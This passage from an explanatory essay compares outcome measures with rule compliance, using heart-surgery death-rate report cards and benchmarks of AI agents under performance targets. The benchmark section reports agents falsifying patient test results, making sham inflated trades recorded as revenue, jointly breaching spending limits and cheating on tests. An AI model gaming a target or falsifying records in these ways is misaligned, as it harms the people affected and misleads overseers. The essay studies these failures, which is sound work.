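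Finally, people can game an outcome measure, sometimes by changing whom they serve. The customer-service company could raise its solved rate by making the assistant harder to reach for customers with difficult problems. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory also predicts that a strong reward for one measured outcome can draw effort away from other outcomes. Rule compliance is less affected by these problems because, for example, a surgical team can count its instruments no matter how ill the patient is.

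### Published death rates for heart surgery

A bypass operation routes blood around blocked arteries in the heart. New York's health department began publishing each hospital's death rate for bypass operations in December 1990 and added rates for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for risk.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, gave several reasons why surgeons might avoid sick patients anyway. Surgeons can see signs of illness that no database contains, and a few unlucky deaths can hurt a surgeon's reputation more than a few lucky survivals help it. In an earlier survey they cite, 63% of heart surgeons said the reports had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

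Dranove and colleagues studied bypass patients and also nearly 1.8 million older Americans who went to hospital with a heart attack between 1987 and 1994, because results from bypass patients alone could reflect either better surgery or healthier patients. Surgeons usually plan a bypass in advance and can decline to do it, but a heart attack is an emergency, so publishing death rates should not change who is in the heart attack group. The researchers used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in New York and Pennsylvania with the change in other states over the same years. They judged how ill people were by their hospital costs and days in hospital during the previous year.

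| Patients | Measure | Estimated effect of publication |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass patients | Illness before surgery | 3.7–5.3% lower |
| Bypass patients | Deaths within a year | 1.0–1.2 points lower |
| All heart-attack patients | Share who had a bypass | 0.6–0.9 points higher |
| Sicker heart-attack patients | Return to hospital with heart failure | About 2.1 points higher, from 9.4% |
| Sicker heart-attack patients | Another heart attack | About 0.4 points higher, from 5.5% |
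| Sicker heart-attack patients | Deaths within a year | 0.4 or 0.8 points higher |

"Sicker" patients are those who had been in hospital in the year before their heart attack. The two estimates for their deaths depend on when publication is assumed to have taken effect, and only the larger is statistically significant. The 2.3-point heart-failure effect given in the paper's text is the difference between sicker and healthier patients. The total for sicker patients is slightly smaller because healthier patients did a little better than before.

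Anyone who read only the published death rates would have seen the first two rows as a success. Dranove and colleagues attribute the fall in deaths to healthier patients, not better surgery. For example, suppose a surgeon operates on 80 healthier patients with a 2% risk of dying and 20 sicker ones with a 10% risk, and risk adjustment doesn't account for the difference. The expected death rate is 3.6%. If the surgeon switches to 95 healthier patients and five sicker ones, it falls to 2.4%. But if the 15 sicker patients who are turned away have a 20% risk of dying without surgery, about 1.5 more of them will die than if they had surgery.

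The evidence that surgeons turned sick patients away is less direct than this example suggests. The average illness of surgical patients can also fall because more healthy people have operations, and the whole increase in bypasses was among healthier patients. Sicker heart-attack patients had bypasses about as often as before in the main comparison, and their bypass rate was about one percentage point lower in a comparison with three neighbouring states. They also had fewer angioplasties, which open arteries less invasively. All three heart procedures in the study became less common on the first day after admission. Doctors may have become more cautious with sick patients in general. Publication also had a benefit, since more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better at treating them.

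Only two states published the reports, so some other local change could explain part of the result, and the statistical tests probably overstate its certainty. Heart failure among sicker patients still rose by about 1.5 points when Dranove and colleagues used only the neighbouring states for comparison. Their data cover at most the first four years of publication, and they warned that the long-run benefits could be large.

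#### Later evidence

Cutler, Huckman and Landrum followed New York's hospitals from 1991 to 1999 in *The Role of Information in Medical Markets* (2004). Hospitals with poor ratings lost relatively healthy patients to competitors and later improved their risk-adjusted death rates. This is evidence that publishing ratings can improve care, and that patients or the doctors who refer them also do some of the selecting. But selection can distort risk-adjusted death rates among bypass patients, so some of the improvement may not be real.

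Chen and Meinecke (2012), in *Do Healthcare Report Cards Cause Providers to Select Patients*, tried to separate surgeons' choices from patients' choices. They studied a period in the early 1990s when Pennsylvania's surgeons had a reason to improve their figures but patients could not yet see them. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) concludes from this research that report cards affect quality and patient selection only when the public can read them.

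Hospitals in Cleveland also reported their results publicly, but deaths there fell no faster than in the rest of Ohio, according to a study included in the systematic review *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*. The 2026 review by Leivaditis and colleagues finds evidence of modest improvements in some outcomes, but also of avoidance of high-risk patients and less willingness to try new techniques.

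Reporting deaths by illness instead of by operation might remove much of the temptation to turn away risky patients, because a hospital cannot improve its figure simply by declining to operate. California and Wisconsin reported deaths this way, and Dranove and colleagues found no robust evidence of patient selection there. Heart failure after heart attacks also fell by 0.6 points relative to states without reports. However, they doubted that these cruder reports affected doctors much, so this is only weak evidence that the change helps.

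### AI agents with a performance target

A surgeon who chooses healthier patients to improve outcome scores doesn't break any rules, but in recent experiments, AI agents with a performance target have broken rules they were given.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) introduces ODCV-Bench, a set of 40 simulated jobs, almost half of them in healthcare. Each job has ethical, legal or safety rules and a target that is hard to reach without breaking them. In one, an agent recruiting patients for a clinical trial must send 50 invitations a day but may invite only patients who meet the medical criteria. Only 30 of the 55 patients on file qualify, and one model changed the test results of the other 25.

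Each job has one version that demands the result outright and another that only mentions what depends on it. Four AI models judged the records of each run, and a run counted as a violation if their median score indicated deliberate misconduct. Violation rates for the 12 main models ranged from 0% to 62.8%. In jobs where a model completed both versions, violations occurred in 34% of runs with an outright demand and 29% of runs without one, so most violations did not depend on a direct order.

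| Model family | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus (4.5 and 4.7) | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT (5.1 and 5.5) | 6.3% | 21.2% |
| Gemini Pro (3.0 and 3.1) | 55.6% | 43.8% |
| Grok (4.1 and 4.20) | 40.0% | 62.8% |

Only the increases for GPT and Grok were clearly larger than chance would explain. Li and colleagues call the benchmark a stress test and warn against reading its rates as estimates of how often agents misbehave in real use. No human checked the AI judges' verdicts. The benchmark has no version without a target, so it can't show how much of the misconduct the target caused.

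*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 open models office tasks in 97 scenarios where finishing the job meant breaking a rule. In half of the comparison runs, the software told the agent to keep going until the work was done and sent it back if it stopped early. This pressure raised the violation rate from 32.2% to 43.6% when the rule was in the organisation's documents, and from 4.7% to 8.5% when the user stated the same rule in the request. The agents had nearly always opened the document containing the rule, so ignorance of the rule explains very little of this. Under pressure, the rate ranged from 1.0% to 89.7% across models.

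An agent can also reach a target without breaking any explicit rule. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), AI agents run simulated coffee businesses. The researchers saw no misconduct when the agents simply tried to earn as much as possible. They then set a revenue target above anything a model had reached and told the agents running two rival roasting firms that they would be replaced if they missed it. In all three runs, two GPT-6 Astra agents sold each other the same goods at about 60 times the market price, and both recorded the sales as revenue. Claude Sonnet 5.5, given the same target, refused to take part.

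The researchers next replaced revenue with profit as the target, and the sham trades continued. A change in the accounting rules made them rare, but the GPT-6 Astra agents then tried to influence the market price that the new rules relied on. One sentence forbidding fraud or warning of an audit stopped the trades at inflated prices. The agents then pursued the target in other ways, such as selling below cost, which was permitted but not what a coffee business would want.

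Targets can also lead agents to break a rule that applies to them as a group. In one experiment in *EAIR* (2026), customer-service agents could each approve payments of up to $20, within a shared limit of $40 a quarter. They exceeded the shared limit in 48 of 60 simulated quarters. In 47 of those, several agents approved payments that were each within the individual limit, so a compliance score for single payments would have been excellent. Stronger pressure to meet service targets raised average payments from about $63 to $72, but the success rate in meeting those targets stayed at 7.3%.

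Pressure is not always the main cause of cheating. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave coding agents tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification, so an honest agent could not pass every test. Two Claude models never cheated in 240 attempts, while three other models cheated in 65–86% of theirs. Extra pressure seemed to increase cheating, but the effect was not statistically significant after correction for testing several hypotheses. Accepting work only if every test passed was apparently enough to prompt the cheating. When the researchers added an instruction to follow the specification and report the conflict, no agent cheated in 280 attempts, which included attempts by two further models.

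Some models are also getting better at following rules in general. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* tested models against their own developers' written rules. Violations fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6, and from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 3.6% for GPT-5.2. These tests covered many kinds of failure and did not focus on performance targets. The results are compatible with those from ODCV-Bench, because a model can follow its rules better overall and still break them when it has a target to meet.

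### Rules that should hold whatever the outcome

Some rules protect rights that belong to people outside the organisation. One scenario in *Unfinished-Bench* involves the records of research participants who have withdrawn their consent. Sharing the records might help finish a valuable project, and an outcome measure would count that benefit. But only the participants can renew their consent. If good enough results could override their refusal, consent would no longer protect people when others had much to gain by ignoring it.

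The case for a firm rule is also strong when harm is irreversible, because outcome measures improve a system only after somebody has seen a bad result. That works for the customer-service company, which could call its customers back, but not when a patient dies in a trial that should have excluded them.

Rules also make it possible to hold someone responsible, since a breach is easier to attribute than a bad outcome. But the overspending in *EAIR* shows that the rule has to cover the right unit. Each agent kept to its own limit, so the organisation needs someone responsible for the total.

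Such rules weaken when people or systems weigh the penalty for breaking them against the benefit. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested 12 models as purchasing agents. An environmental regulation required certified suppliers, the cheapest of which cost $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. Ten models complied every time when given a plain command with no mention of a fine. When the researchers mentioned an unlikely fine of $2,400, compliance fell to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and 48% for Gemma 4 31B, though five models still complied every time. Li and colleagues argue that agents should treat legal and ethical requirements as limits on the available plans, not as penalties to weigh against the reward. In constrained optimisation, a penalty is another weighted goal, and its weight may be too low to prevent a breach.

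Firm rules need exceptions, since a rule against interrupting another team's work could do harm in an emergency. The person or agent under pressure to meet the target should not grant those exceptions. In a sample of violations that Lee and colleagues examined, the most common way of breaking the rules was to use an emergency option when its conditions did not apply.

### What rules alone leave unexamined

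No rule stopped New York's surgeons from declining a patient, and a sensible rule against it would be hard to write because surgery is too dangerous for some people. Every surgeon could have complied perfectly while sicker patients got worse care. Dranove and colleagues could detect the harm because they measured outcomes for all heart attack patients, and no surgeon's reputation depended on that figure.

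The objections to outcome measures are therefore much stronger against rewarding outcomes than against measuring them. Luck can ruin one surgeon's annual figure but largely averages out over a state and several years. A result that arrives too late for this year's bonus can still change next year's policy. The dispute over which outcomes count is harder to avoid, but it remains even when an organisation measures only compliance, because staff still decide how much speed, cost and care matter, and nobody sees how those decisions affect people.

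### Three ways to combine rules and outcomes

An organisation can enforce its rules and monitor outcomes without tying rewards to those outcomes, as in the five-step procedure for the customer-service assistant. It can instead set outcome targets and treat the rules as limits on how staff or software may meet them. Or an outside body can collect data on the outcomes and decide how to use it.

| | Outcomes monitored, not rewarded | Outcome targets within rules | Outcomes held by an outside body |
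|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation to game the outcome | Low | High | Low, unless the body publishes rankings or sets penalties |
| Pressure to improve | Low, unless a bad result forces a review | High | Moderate, or high with publication |
| Chance of finding misweighting | Good, if managers want to know | Poor for goals outside the target | Good, if the body follows everyone affected |
| Protection of rights | Depends on enforcement of the rules | Weakest when the target is out of reach | Depends on enforcement of the rules |
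| Responsibility for a bad outcome | Often unclear | Clear, but possibly unfair | Clear only if the body can demand action |
| Main practical difficulty | Managers can ignore the results | Somebody must keep closing loopholes | The body needs data and expertise |

**Monitoring without rewards** has a long history in heart surgery. Surgeons have kept registries of their results since the 1950s to learn from them, according to Leivaditis and colleagues, and about 95% of American heart surgery programmes now contribute to a national database. In a survey cited in *The Effect of Feedback on Surgeon Performance*, 90% of heart and chest surgeons wanted individual results collected but not published. Surgeons have an obvious interest in keeping their results private, and private monitoring can fail badly. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary in England, concerns about excess deaths in children's heart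 surgery went unaddressed for years. Meta's leaders likewise had evidence of bad experiences from a 2021 survey, which the public saw only after litigation. CoffeeBench's results support dropping unreachable targets, but its agents were still trying to maximise profit, so it did not test monitoring without rewards.

**Targets within rules** have been tested mainly on AI agents in simulations, with mixed results. Stating clearly that the rule comes first eliminated cheating in the coding tasks, and banning fraud stopped the sham coffee trades. But the ODCV-Bench agents also had explicit rules, and most models broke them in at least a quarter of runs. Targets within rules seem to work best when the instruction states the rule next to the target and says that reporting failure is acceptable. An organisation would have to test this for each model it uses. These experiments don't show how managers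 would behave when offered a bonus.

**Outside measurement** has the most evidence from real institutions, and that evidence is also mixed. In New York and Pennsylvania, surgeons did not do the calculation themselves, but they could still choose their patients. In England, heart surgeons have published audit results since 1994, and the health regulator became involved by 2007. *Professional autonomy and surveillance* notes the same worry about high-risk patients there, and evidence that patients seldom use such figures to make decisions. Publication may therefore work more through surgeons' concern for their reputations than through patients' choices, and that concern also tempts them to avoid high-risk patients.

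The prospect of an audit doesn't affect every AI model either. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, a notice that a human would review every file change had no clear effect across the three models that cheated in the main test. In exploratory comparisons, the notice reduced cheating by GPT-5.6 from 97% to 75% of attempts and by Kimi K3 from 95% to 43%, but hardly affected DeepSeek or Qwen.

An outside body could follow everyone with the illness, as Dranove and colleagues did, report results for whole hospitals or regions without ranking anyone, and require a review when results get worse. That would keep temptation low, as private monitoring does, while making bad results harder to ignore. Hospital-wide reporting might also meet less resistance, since 69% of the surveyed surgeons thought death rates should be reported only at that level. Outcome targets are easier to defend where results come quickly,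 are hard to fake and cover most of what people want, such as whether a repaired lift is running again. Neither heart surgery nor chatbot advice meets any of these conditions well.
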